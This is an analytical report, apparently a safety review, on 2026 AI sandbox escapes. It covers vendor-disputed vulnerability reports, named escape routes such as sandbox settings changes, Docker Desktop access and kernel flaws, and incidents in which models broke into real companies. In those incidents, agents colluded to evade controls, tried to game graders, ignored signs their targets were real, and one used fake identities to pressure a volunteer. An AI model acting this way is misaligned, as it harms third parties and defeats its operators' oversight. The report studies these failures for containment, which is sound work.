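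Unlike the first Cowork report, the second describes a flaw that a misaligned model could use. On July 23, 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI disclosed SharedRoot, an attack on Cowork for Macs. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, the attack began inside the virtual machine where the agent runs, used a flaw in Linux to take control of that machine, and ended with access to files across the Mac. Accomplish AI says one short instruction was enough to make the agent carry out the whole attack. People had worked out the steps beforehand.

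Techzine reports that Anthropic classed SharedRoot as "informative" and issued no specific patch, though the latest version of Cowork runs in the cloud by default. Linux developers had fixed the underlying flaw in mid-June. Both facts make it reasonable not to treat the report as urgent. But Anthropic had written in May that Cowork's virtual machine was designed to protect against Claude behaving in a misaligned way, and that the agent could see nothing on the host except the folders it was given. SharedRoot is evidence against that claim for the local version. Anthropic had turned down Armadin's report in much the same way, but that report is much less relevant to containing a model.

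### Reports that OpenAI declined

OpenAI has declined to treat at least four reports about Codex as vulnerabilities needing a fix. Some of its reasons are more convincing than others when the suspected attacker is the agent itself.

The oldest of these flaws came closest to being judged "working as designed". NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which a malicious software library rewrote the project's instructions to Codex. Codex trusts those instructions by design, and it followed them. In August 2025 OpenAI concluded that the attack added no significant risk beyond that of the malicious library itself, and planned no change. NVIDIA called this a fair assessment, since the library could already run code.

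The same verdict applies to a misaligned model, but for a different reason. The attack was meant to turn a well-behaved agent against its user, which is unnecessary if the agent is already misaligned. However, Codex also left text in its code that kept a second model from mentioning the harmful change in its summary for reviewers. A misaligned agent could write such text unprompted, so this part of the finding is still relevant as evidence about how easily an agent can mislead a model that reports on its work, though not as evidence about sandboxes.

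Cymulate's report of February 2026 is the clearest case of a vendor closing a report about a flaw that matters for containment. It described how an agent inside Codex's sandbox could change settings so that later commands ran outside the sandbox. OpenAI closed the report as informational after eight days because it considered prompt injection out of scope. Cymulate replied that prompt injection was only the way the attack was delivered, and that the fault lay in what the sandbox allowed. For containment, Cymulate is right, because a misaligned model could change the settings without any prompt injection.

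Another reason OpenAI gave was that changing those settings required the user's approval. Cymulate replied that its demonstration showed no approval prompt in a new project, and OpenAI did not answer. If OpenAI is right, whether a model could use the flaw depends on the deployment, but if Cymulate is right, the model needs only a restart. Current versions may differ, since Barbaste and colleagues found some of Codex's configuration folders protected against writing.

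The remaining two disputes were about settings. In February 2026, Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys and discloses vulnerabilities, reported a way to bypass the Codex sandbox. OpenAI reproduced the behaviour but rejected the report in April, saying the behaviour was out of scope for its bug bounty and not part of the "default Codex product surface".

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 2* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes a flaw that Lisichkin reported to three vendors. An agent in Cursor, Codex or Gemini CLI could use Docker Desktop, a common program for running containers, to reach files outside the sandbox. Cursor rated the flaw high and fixed it. The Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already covered the risk. OpenAI agreed the behaviour was unintended and paid for the report, but classed it as informational and declined a CVE because the route required a setting that is off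 by default. Lisichkin describes a fix only for Cursor, although Pillar's overview of its series lists the finding as fixed.

OpenAI's distinction between default and optional settings makes sense for a vendor. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the sandbox and the approval policy as separate layers, and users who need more access can loosen either. The company cannot promise that a loosened sandbox will confine an agent as much as a strict one. An operator should therefore check the setting, because the finding applies only where it is on. If agents need it on for their work, the finding applies in full, however OpenAI labeled it.

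### Flaws that drop out and flaws that never appear

Most published flaws in AI software probably have nothing to do with a confined model, since most of the software in the advisory datasets described earlier is not an agent harness. For example, a flaw that lets one customer of a chat service read another's messages is a serious privacy failure, but it does not help an agent on a developer's laptop escape.

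The objection is largely correct, so totals from those datasets can't be used to measure containment. But it would go too far if it excluded every flaw in a web interface or a shared service, because an agent that can reach such a service over the network is in the same position as an outside attacker. Check Point found that anyone able to reach the development assistant in Google's Agent Development Kit could run code, and that flaw would matter for an agent on the same network. The zero-day that OpenAI's models used in July was in a package mirror, so no list of harness flaws would include it.

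The opposite complaint is that the public record may never include the flaws most relevant to a misaligned model. For example, Anthropic's bug bounty rules exclude cases where a user lets Claude Code edit project files without asking for approval and other software on the machine then runs those files. Anthropic considers this the user's responsibility, not a vulnerability. Pillar found the same kind of behaviour in Cursor and Antigravity, and Cursor issued fixes for it.

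Anthropic took a similar position on consent, according to Adversa AI's *TrustFall*. It declined a report about projects that run commands once the user has said they trust the folder, arguing that accepting the trust prompt means accepting the project's whole configuration. That is defensible when a user opens someone else's project, but it works less well when an agent changes the configuration afterwards, since the user agreed to the project as it was. Adversa AI also demonstrated a version of the attack for automated build systems, where nobody is present to give consent.

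Vendors have good reasons for these scope rules. A bug bounty has to exclude problems that nobody can fully fix, or the vendor would keep paying for new prompt injections indefinitely. Customers also gain little from an alert about an attack that requires the attacker to control their computer already. The rules are misleading as evidence only when someone takes "out of scope" to mean that an attack could not happen.

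Ashkenazi and Tsukerman submitted more than 81 reports and obtained 18 CVEs, some not yet public. Their 13 reports of sandbox escapes, the most relevant to containment, led to one CVE. They say that most large vendors fixed bugs quickly but were slow to assign CVEs, so a missing CVE does not mean that the vendor disputed the flaw.

### A rule for reading an advisory

An advisory counts as evidence about containment if an agent that already chooses its own actions could use the flaw to cause an effect its operators meant to prevent. The conditions the flaw requires must also hold where the agent runs.

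The first step in applying the rule is to remove everything the outsider did to steer the agent and see where the attack now starts. The advisory passes this step if the attack starts with the agent's own commands, files or output, or with a service the agent can reach. It is excluded if the attack starts with a program on the host or an account the agent lacks. The second step is to check the remaining conditions, such as a setting, an installed program or a user's click. The last step is to check where the effect falls, because an attack that only makes the agent misbehave inside its sandbox is no evidence about the boundary.

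The severity score cannot replace these checks. OSV's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) rates the Claude Code sandbox flaw 7.7 and classifies it as a network attack that needs no privileges, but Kalendarov and colleagues describe it as a local attack from sandbox to host. The score's fields for harm to systems beyond the vulnerable one are all set to "none", even though the flaw let sandboxed code act on the host.

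| Flaw | Start, without the steering | What else must be true | Evidence about containment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code settings (CVE-2026-25725) | Code in the sandbox | The user restarts the program | Yes |
| Claude Code command check (CVE-2026-25723) | The agent's own command | The "accept edits" feature is on | Only with that setting |
| SharedRoot in Claude Cowork | Code in the virtual machine | Cowork runs locally, with the Linux flaw unfixed | Yes, for such machines |
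| Docker Desktop route in Codex | Code in the sandbox | Docker Desktop is present and the optional access is on | Only with those settings |
| Claude Cowork upload to an approved domain | The agent's own request | The agent has a key to an outside account | Only if it can get one |
| Armadin's Claude Cowork finding | Code on the host | Not applicable | No |
| Claude Code trust prompt (CVE-2026-33068) | A stranger's project, before the agent starts | Not applicable | No |

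The last entry is the least obviously useful to a misaligned model. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-33068* explains that a malicious project could make Claude Code skip asking whether the user trusts the folder. This helps an outside attacker get an agent running with few checks, but an agent already working in the folder is past the point where Claude Code asks.

Some advisories describe what a flaw leads to but not where the attack starts. Those flaws are best left unclassified until the finder's report or the fix shows the starting point.

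## What models did when a way out existed

People devised nearly all the attacks in these advisories and then had an agent carry them out. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and others disclosed cases in which models also devised the attacks. The models reached the internet from test environments that should have been cut off from it, and most went on to break into real organisations' systems.

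All the cases come from cybersecurity tests. Most of the models were told to attack something and ran without the filters that block hacking in commercial products. The cases are therefore poor evidence of how often an ordinary coding agent would leave its sandbox, but better evidence of which controls fail and how long it takes anyone to notice.

### OpenAI's first warnings, May 8 to July 7

The OpenAI agents involved worked in containers that were supposed to have no direct internet access. They could download software from Artifactory, the internal package mirror, using a credential that many of them shared. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the mirror gave them a common place to leave files.

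OpenAI's technical report begins on May 8, when an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible, because it depended on online files the agent could not open. The agent tried to reach the files through the mirror and failed, but it left a file there. On May 12 an agent in another run left a note asking for a file it needed, and by the next day other agents were finding such notes and adding their own. They did not need to exploit a vulnerability, because OpenAI had set up the system with a shared credential that let them write to the mirror. The separation between agents was the first control to fail.

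By May 26 agents had also reached the internet, this time through a vulnerability in the mirror, helped by information on the message board. At about the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and getting internet access it should not have had. Nearly eight weeks later, an alert led OpenAI to stop the activity.

The next stage involved ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must build a working attack on a piece of software. On June 26, agents working on it used another previously unknown flaw to make themselves administrators of the mirror. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the scanning to the ExploitGym run and recognised that agents were using the mirror to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop, and it continued.

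Detection worked on June 27. The tool raised the alarm within a day and the responders understood much of what they saw, so the failure was in the decision that followed. A hacking evaluation produces suspicious traffic even when nothing is wrong, which may have made the alert easier to dismiss.

The agents' traffic brought the mirror down late on July 4. An alert on July 5 led responders to an unauthorised administrator account, and they took the mirror offline. Over two days OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work, blocked the vulnerable routes and restricted what agents could request. It also reported the vulnerability to JFrog, which makes Artifactory.

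Rebuilding the mirror erased the message board only as a side effect. One team had seen the board in May and the June responders had identified it. But according to OpenAI's August summary, the leaders responsible for this response did not know about the board or what the communication between agents meant.

OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. The fixes dealt with the flaw responders had found, but agents could still reach the mirror, which could still reach the internet, and agents were online again the next day.

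### The intrusion and its discovery, July 8 to 21

The new route used another previously unknown vulnerability in the mirror. Many of the agents ran on an internal research model that had trained during the weeks when the first board and the first internet access existed. OpenAI later found that both the model's probing of its surroundings and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had increased over part of that training. Wiping the old messages from the mirror could not undo habits the model had already acquired.

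On July 10 an agent found 14 credentials that users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, had exposed online. It posted them to a new message board. Starting on July 11, agents used such credentials and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on its production servers. In under 13 hours they went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. By July 13 they had run code on 41 production workers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data.

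OpenAI's monitoring did not help end the attack. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt think an unexpected outside process probably killed them (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13.

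When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, it did not yet know which model was behind it, as Willison (2026) notes. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. By then, OpenAI's agents had turned back to OpenAI's network. On July 19, some of them escaped a container through a publicly known Linux kernel flaw that was still unpatched on that machine. Agents in a separate run took administrator control of a research cluster. Unusual activity involving the mirror's credentials set off an alert the same day.

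Responders then found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. On July 20 Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own intrusion, which connected the two investigations. OpenAI (2026) announced the connection on July 21 and wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The July 19 alert was internal, but by then the agents had been online for 11 days, and Hugging Face had shut them out six days before the alert.

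### What METR and Redwood found

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that roughly 700 of these agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells.

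OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part in the attack. Roughly 500 of those that used the board did not join either. But once the attack gathered pace, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board took part.

OpenAI's first disclosure described models intent on finding solutions to the benchmark. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. The board had already found a way to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks, but the agents wrongly thought the scorer would reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this. OpenAI confirms that the attack did not improve their scores.

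Impossible tasks help explain why agents looked for a way around the rules. Before the incident, 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Impossible tasks do less to explain why so many agents joined an attack on another company. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical but expected it to help the group, and they were generally inclined to help their peers. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

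The investigation had real limits. OpenAI set its period, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the published text, though it did not pay for the work. The seven agreed questions did not cover how well safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training or how well OpenAI responded. The attacks on OpenAI's network after July 13 were also out of scope. The investigators could not run the research model themselves.

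The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of this material, even though Sol was one of the two models they were investigating. They caught errors in Sol's analysis and expected that others remained. Some records of the agents' actions were also unreliable.

The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the explanation of why the agents acted as they did. Wijk and colleagues traced a random sample of messages to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that the agents in their transcripts produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The explanation relies on the agents' written reasoning, which Sol often selected and summarised. The investigators worried that Sol's interpretation was too charitable to the agents.

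### Anthropic's three incidents, then four

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own evaluations. On July 23 it began reviewing 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and by the next day it had found three incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six runs gained access to the systems of three real organisations. All six involved a test environment operated by Irregular, an outside company that evaluates models' hacking skills.

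Claude's task was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into a machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the network open. Claude therefore did not have to defeat any control to get online.

The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

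- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share a name with the fictional target. It did so in four separate runs, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of production data. In every run its reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude then used to get further into its infrastructure. Early in the run the model had reasoned that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but it then decided that it was in a simulation and did not reconsider.
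- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic cautiously suggested that newer models might be responding better, since the newest of the three was the one that stopped. But in September, Anthropic (2026) reported that when it reran the research model from points within the original transcript, the model usually continued the attack. Its original decision to stop may therefore have been luck.

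The September assessment also raised the total to four incidents and seven runs. The July search had missed a separate batch of transcripts from runs with internet access, which Anthropic found in August while collecting material for METR. The batch included a January 2026 run in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. That run was not among the 141,006, so dividing four by that number would not give an accurate incident rate.

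Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is reassuring about the total number of severe incidents, although it depends on one Claude model recognising misconduct in other Claude models' transcripts.

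METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. METR does not appear to have published any findings yet. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view of Anthropic's internal risk report. The reviewers worked only from that report and did not have the access promised for the incident investigation, so their review cannot replace that investigation.

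### Other cases from the same summer

Models from two other developers also got out of Irregular's test environment. On August 4, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had broken into a real website during an Irregular exercise and operated the site with credentials it found. As with Opus 4.7, the site had the same name as a fictional target, and the prompt had wrongly stated that there was no internet access. Irregular had told OpenAI about the incident on July 29.

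Meta confirmed a similar case on August 5. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. According to Channelwise, Irregular called it a basic configuration error and denied that it was a sophisticated attack or a sandbox escape. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned both Meta's containment and its ability to detect such behaviour as it happens.

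Models from three developers broke into real systems, but the openings were all in one supplier's test environment, so these cases are not independent. They are good evidence that several companies' models will use an opening, and much weaker evidence about how often test environments have one.

The case of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a different origin. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Frontier Security, a US research firm, had tested the model in free sandbox software from the UK's AI Security Institute. RANE (2026) attributes the escape to a network misconfiguration in that software. Cyber Security News' *Kimi K3 AI Model Escapes Sandbox During Security Test to Fetch Answers* (2026) reports that once online, the model looked for answers to its assigned problems. It did not try to break into other companies.

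Frontier Security argued that the test showed a lack of guardrails in a model that anyone can download. The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshots AI model breaks out of testing environment researchers say*, a Reuters story, also reports the firm's warning that hostile users could exploit this. The escape only weakly supports the argument, because models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also used openings when tested with reduced safeguards. Open weights matter more after the test, because Moonshot cannot recall copies of Kimi K3 that other people have downloaded, whereas OpenAI could shut down its research model in July.

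AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an incident of its own, during 122 runs of a hacking exercise between July 25 and 28. AISI had allowed the agents to use the internet so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 invented several identities to press a volunteer into accepting malicious code for an open-source project, but the volunteer refused.

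### Unknown flaws and open networks

| Case | How the model got online | Furthest outcome | Who noticed | Time until noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Unknown flaws in the package mirror | Break-in and data exfiltration | Hugging Face, then OpenAI's monitoring | 11 days for OpenAI's July 19 alert, counting from July 8 |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Network left open in a partner's tests | Break-ins and data exfiltration | Anthropic, in old transcripts | About three months for the April activity, seven for the January run |
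| OpenAI's model at Irregular | Network left open | Break-in to a website | Irregular | Not stated |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Network left open at Irregular | Break-in and changes to a company's systems | Not stated | Not stated |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Misconfigured sandbox network | Unauthorised internet access | Frontier Security | Not stated |
| AISI's exercise | Access allowed on purpose | Attempted attacks on real people and projects | AISI's security monitoring | Up to three days |

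In the Hugging Face incident, the test environment gave OpenAI's models no direct internet access, as OpenAI stated in an update of July 28, so they needed the zero-day in the mirror to get online. Summaries often wrongly attribute this incident, along with the others, to misconfiguration. Willison (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes a news report that called Meta's error "similar to previously disclosed incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic". That comparison is right for Anthropic and for OpenAI's model at Irregular, which OpenAI had disclosed a day earlier, but not for the Hugging Face incident.

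Unknown flaws explain only part of what went wrong at OpenAI. A credential shared by design made the first message board possible, Hugging Face users had left their own credentials exposed, and the kernel flaw used on July 19 was already public. A stricter setup would have slowed the agents down even if the mirror had the same zero-days.

A list of published harness flaws would have given little warning of these cases. The July zero-days became public only after the models had used them, and one is now listed as CVE-2026-66384. A network path left open at a testing company is not assigned a CVE number. The kernel flaw is the clear exception, but OpenAI's agents had already been online for more than a week when they used it.

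The open-network cases count as escapes under this report's definition, though Irregular's objection to the word is partly fair. A model that gets out through an open network has shown that it will use an opening, but not that it could have made one. Only the Hugging Face incident is evidence of both.

Detection was slow whatever the cause. In the two Anthropic break-ins where the company could reach the victims, neither organisation had noticed. PyPI's automatic systems removed the malicious package after about an hour, but nobody traced it to Anthropic at the time. AISI did much better, stopping every run within an hour of its alert. AISI was partly lucky, because the alert came from general security monitoring and the agent had sent data through Tor, an anonymity network whose traffic stands out.

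### Whether the harness or the model failed

In July Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". There was a reasonable case for this, because the prompts told Claude that it was offline, instructed it to break into something and set no limits on where it could look. Such exercises also deliberately include realistic details, so a convincing target did not prove that Claude had left the simulation.

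By September Anthropic had changed its view, writing that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from Claude's own statements about them. In one experiment, researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the PyPI transcript after adding clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another experiment, researchers showed copies of the model single outputs from the incident without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

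Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted evidence to justify continuing, and that it was willing to risk harm to finish a task. By Anthropic's account, Opus 4.7 accepted that its target was a real company but assumed the company was within the exercise's scope. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it had no authorisation, so clearer instructions might have prevented much of the harm in its four runs. The experiments with Mythos 5 give less reason to think clearer instructions would have helped with that model.

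The case for an alignment failure is stronger at OpenAI. The task instructions told agents to use one particular vulnerability, and the agents had to defeat several controls to do otherwise. They often acknowledged in their reasoning that they were going out of bounds. OpenAI accepts that this was "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario" and points to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, very long runs and messages from other agents.

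It is fair to call an attack by 700 agents an "outlier". The word is less convincing for the underlying tendency to go out of bounds when a task proves hard, because that also appeared at Anthropic, where each agent worked alone. AISI had a similar problem with impossible tasks, because an error in some of its prompts led agents to think that no permitted solution existed, but some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the exercise properly.

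Much of the dispute disappears once two failures are separated. The first is that the harness, or the people who configured it, left a way out. The second is the model's behaviour in taking it and in what it did next. Anthropic now holds that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents and that Claude should have behaved well even without it. Treating the cases only as configuration errors would leave the model's behaviour uncorrected the next time a control fails.

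None of these models is known to have sought escape for its own sake. Anthropic found no sign that Claude pursued any goal beyond the exercise. Some of OpenAI's agents went further and neglected their own tasks to collect credentials and access for the group, but their purpose was still to pass an evaluation. OpenAI found that its agents aimed their deception at the automated graders, and it saw little sign that they tried to thwart human reviewers.

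OpenAI needed weeks to recognise what its agents were doing and Anthropic needed months, although neither company's models were making a serious effort to avoid human attention. A model that wanted to get out and tried to stay hidden could presumably have gone unnoticed for longer. But orders to hack, a lack of filters and days of computing time did a lot to make these escapes possible, and few agents in ordinary use operate under all three conditions.

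### Outcomes that did not occur

No developer has reported that a model copied its own weights. The evidence is strongest for Anthropic, which stated in July that Claude had not exfiltrated itself in any of the first three incidents. Anthropic also ran those evaluations on infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems. The question matters little for Kimi K3, because Moonshot had already published the weights.

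OpenAI's position on whether weights were stolen is less clear. The timeline in its August summary includes no theft of weights, and the company says the incident did not affect customer data or its products. This is weaker than an explicit finding that the weights were safe, which matters because agents had gained administrator control of a research cluster and reached credentials for other internal services. OpenAI later moved the research model's weights to restricted storage and began changing the keys that protect them, but it would have had good reason to do this even if nothing had been taken.

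There is also no report of a model running outside its operator's control. At Hugging Face, agents installed a small program that fetched and carried out their commands, but the models stayed on OpenAI's systems, in runs that OpenAI had started. The incident came close to a rogue deployment as defined earlier. OpenAI had authorised the individual agents, but the people in charge did not know that about 1,200 of them were pursuing a joint project.

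Several attempts to cause further damage failed. Agents modified a private Hugging Face repository and proposed a change to its code, but the proposed change was never merged or released. They also planted a tampered software image in OpenAI's mirror, and OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload had run it. In AISI's exercise, where the agents already had internet access, none tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's systems.

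## Tests of whether models can and will leave a sandbox

Most of the 2026 incidents began with an open network, so they provide little evidence about whether a model could get out of a properly built sandbox or how often it would try. Researchers have tested ability (whether a model can get out when told to) separately from propensity (whether it tries when nobody has asked).

### Why an estimate needs both

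The chance of an escape during one run is the product of three probabilities:

P(escape) = P(a way out exists) × P(the model tries, if one exists) × P(it succeeds, if it tries)

Published flaws are evidence about the first probability, propensity tests about the second, and ability tests about the third. A model will escape only if it both tries to leave and has the skill to succeed. If a model is willing to try but lacks the skill, a more capable successor might still escape.

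Even a small propensity to leave the sandbox matters because agents run so often. If a model tries to leave once in 10,000 runs, every run has a way out, and half of the attempts succeed, a million runs would produce about 50 escapes. For scale, Anthropic's search for incidents covered 481 million transcripts. The runs are also not independent, because one agent's success can help others, as it did when OpenAI's agents left one another notes.

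If the model is assumed to be misaligned, as researchers assume in a control evaluation, the second probability would be close to 1. The estimate then depends on the model's ability and on which flaws are present. The model might still pass up most of its chances and wait for a good one.

### Breaking out of containers on request

Researchers at AISI and the University of Oxford released SandboxEscapeBench in March 2026 to measure whether models can escape a sandbox. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) describes a nested design in which the model works in a container and has to read a file stored outside it, in the virtual machine that holds the container.

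The 18 scenarios cover three layers. Four concern orchestration (the software that manages groups of containers), eight concern the software that runs each container, and six concern the kernel. Each scenario contains a planted weakness of a documented kind, for which a working attack already exists. Some weaknesses are misconfigurations, such as a container with excessive privileges, and others are old, unpatched vulnerabilities. The model is told that it is in a container and has to get out, but not which weakness is present. It has a command line, usually with administrator rights inside the container, and nobody monitors the system for intruders.

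Nine models had five attempts at each scenario, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) per attempt. A security expert rated the scenarios from 1 to 5 by how long a specialist would need to solve them, and two others checked the ratings. The largest models did well at levels 1 and 2, which a specialist could solve in under 30 minutes. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of their attempts at level 3, and no model succeeded at level 4 or 5. Over all 18 scenarios, these two models escaped in about half of their attempts. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 escaped in 18%, and GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights anyone can download, escaped in 16%.

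Those results were out of date within about two months. Marchand and colleagues revised the paper after testing newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Mythos Preview solved every scenario at least once in five attempts. AISI's summary of the benchmark, which says that no model solved the hardest scenarios, describes only the first set of models.

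The paper compares this 100% with 56% for Opus 4.5, but the 56% is the share of attempts that succeeded, while the 100% is the share of scenarios solved at least once. Mythos Preview failed 14 attempts, so if it had five at each scenario, it succeeded in about 84% of them. It also had up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the original limit. In the first round, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so the larger budget probably explains some of the improvement. Even so, going from no successes on the hardest scenarios to at least one on each is a big change.

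In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures, the model crashed its own sandbox while attacking it and could no longer issue commands. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and end the agent's work. This is somewhat reassuring for operators, provided someone investigates the crash instead of just restarting the agent.

The scores also depend partly on willingness. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of attempts, against 50% for the older GPT-5. It refused four of the 18 scenarios at the outset, and in 92% of its failures it stopped working before its tokens ran out, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 never gave up early. Marchand and colleagues suggest that newer training may have weakened GPT-5.2's skills as an agent, but its refusals and early stops suggest that it may have been less willing to break out rather than less able. If so, a misaligned version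 of it might score higher.

In a separate experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 what kind of weakness to look for, which helped both models when their token budgets were small. With larger budgets, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard scenarios but made little difference to GPT-5. Finding the flaw is therefore part of the difficulty for some models, and an agent that can read published advisories may have less searching to do.

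While building the benchmark, the researchers found four escape routes that they had not planted. Models had used two of them to log in to the virtual machine with default credentials. The researchers specialised in this problem and still left openings, which bears on the first probability as well as the third. This is only an anecdote, though, and the planted weaknesses don't show how often real containers have one. Marchand and colleagues warn against treating their results as the likelihood of a break-in at a defended company.

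### One virtual machine, three rounds

SandboxEscapeBench does not cover escapes from virtual machines or the use of unknown flaws, but a trial by the security firm Trail of Bits in August 2026 involved both. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, Dinaburg (2026) describes asking GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model specialised for security work, to escape from a virtual machine on his own Linux computer and read a file on the host.

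After each round Dinaburg updated the software and let the agent try again:

| Round | State of the host's software | What the agent relied on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some weeks out of date | A recently disclosed flaw | The host crashed |
| 2 | Updated through the operating system's usual channel | Flaws that had public fixes, which this channel had not delivered | Escape |
| 3 | Virtualisation software rebuilt from the newest source code, with few features | Several previously unknown flaws and one that the usual channel had left unfixed | Escape |

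The second round is the most relevant to ordinary operators. Dinaburg had installed every update his system offered and was still exposed, partly because the developers of one component had fixed a bug without labelling it as a security problem. An operator who watches only for CVEs would have missed that fix. In the third round, the agent worked for about 12 hours and abandoned several approaches before it succeeded. Dinaburg writes that he mainly had to restart the computer when it froze.

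Dinaburg's count of three escapes is slightly generous. The attack in the first round locked up the host about an hour after the start and never read the file. He had no doubt that it would have worked with more revision, which is plausible given the later rounds, but it would count as a failure under SandboxEscapeBench's rules.

The agent also had help that a confined model would lack. Dinaburg ran it on the host and connected it to the virtual machine, because he expected its attempts to crash the virtual machine. An agent on the host can keep working after a crash, and may be able to inspect the software it is trying to defeat. This matters less than it did in Armadin's attack on Claude Cowork, which started on the host and went inward, because the agent's final attack went from the virtual machine to the host. But the trial did not test whether a model could have developed that attack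 entirely from inside the virtual machine.

Dinaburg had also turned off some of the processor's security protections. The agent noticed and tried to exploit this, but found the method too unreliable. He used an older release of his operating system, which receives some fixes late or not at all. That matters less in the third round, by which time he had replaced much of the relevant software.

The trial involved one researcher, one computer and one model, so it can't yield a success rate. It does show that a current model can find and combine unknown flaws to escape a virtual machine, which many people treat as the safe choice for running agents. Dinaburg concludes that a virtual machine alone will no longer reliably contain a sufficiently capable agent. That is reasonable if it means that containment can't be counted on, rather than that such agents will usually escape. The result also bears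 on SandboxEscapeBench, whose safety depends on an outer virtual machine, although AISI's was hardened and Dinaburg's was the one he would normally use.

### Attempts nobody asked for

In the ability tests, the model was told to escape. To test propensity, researchers give the model an ordinary goal, leave a way out of the sandbox, and see whether the model uses it. The way out should be easy to use, or the result will also depend on the model's skill.

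Anthropic ran such a test, with a deliberately weakened sandbox, before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported that the new model was less inclined to escape. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. The first two figures are too close to rank those models, but the drop from 39% is large. This drop also matters to ordinary customers because Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), is available to all users.

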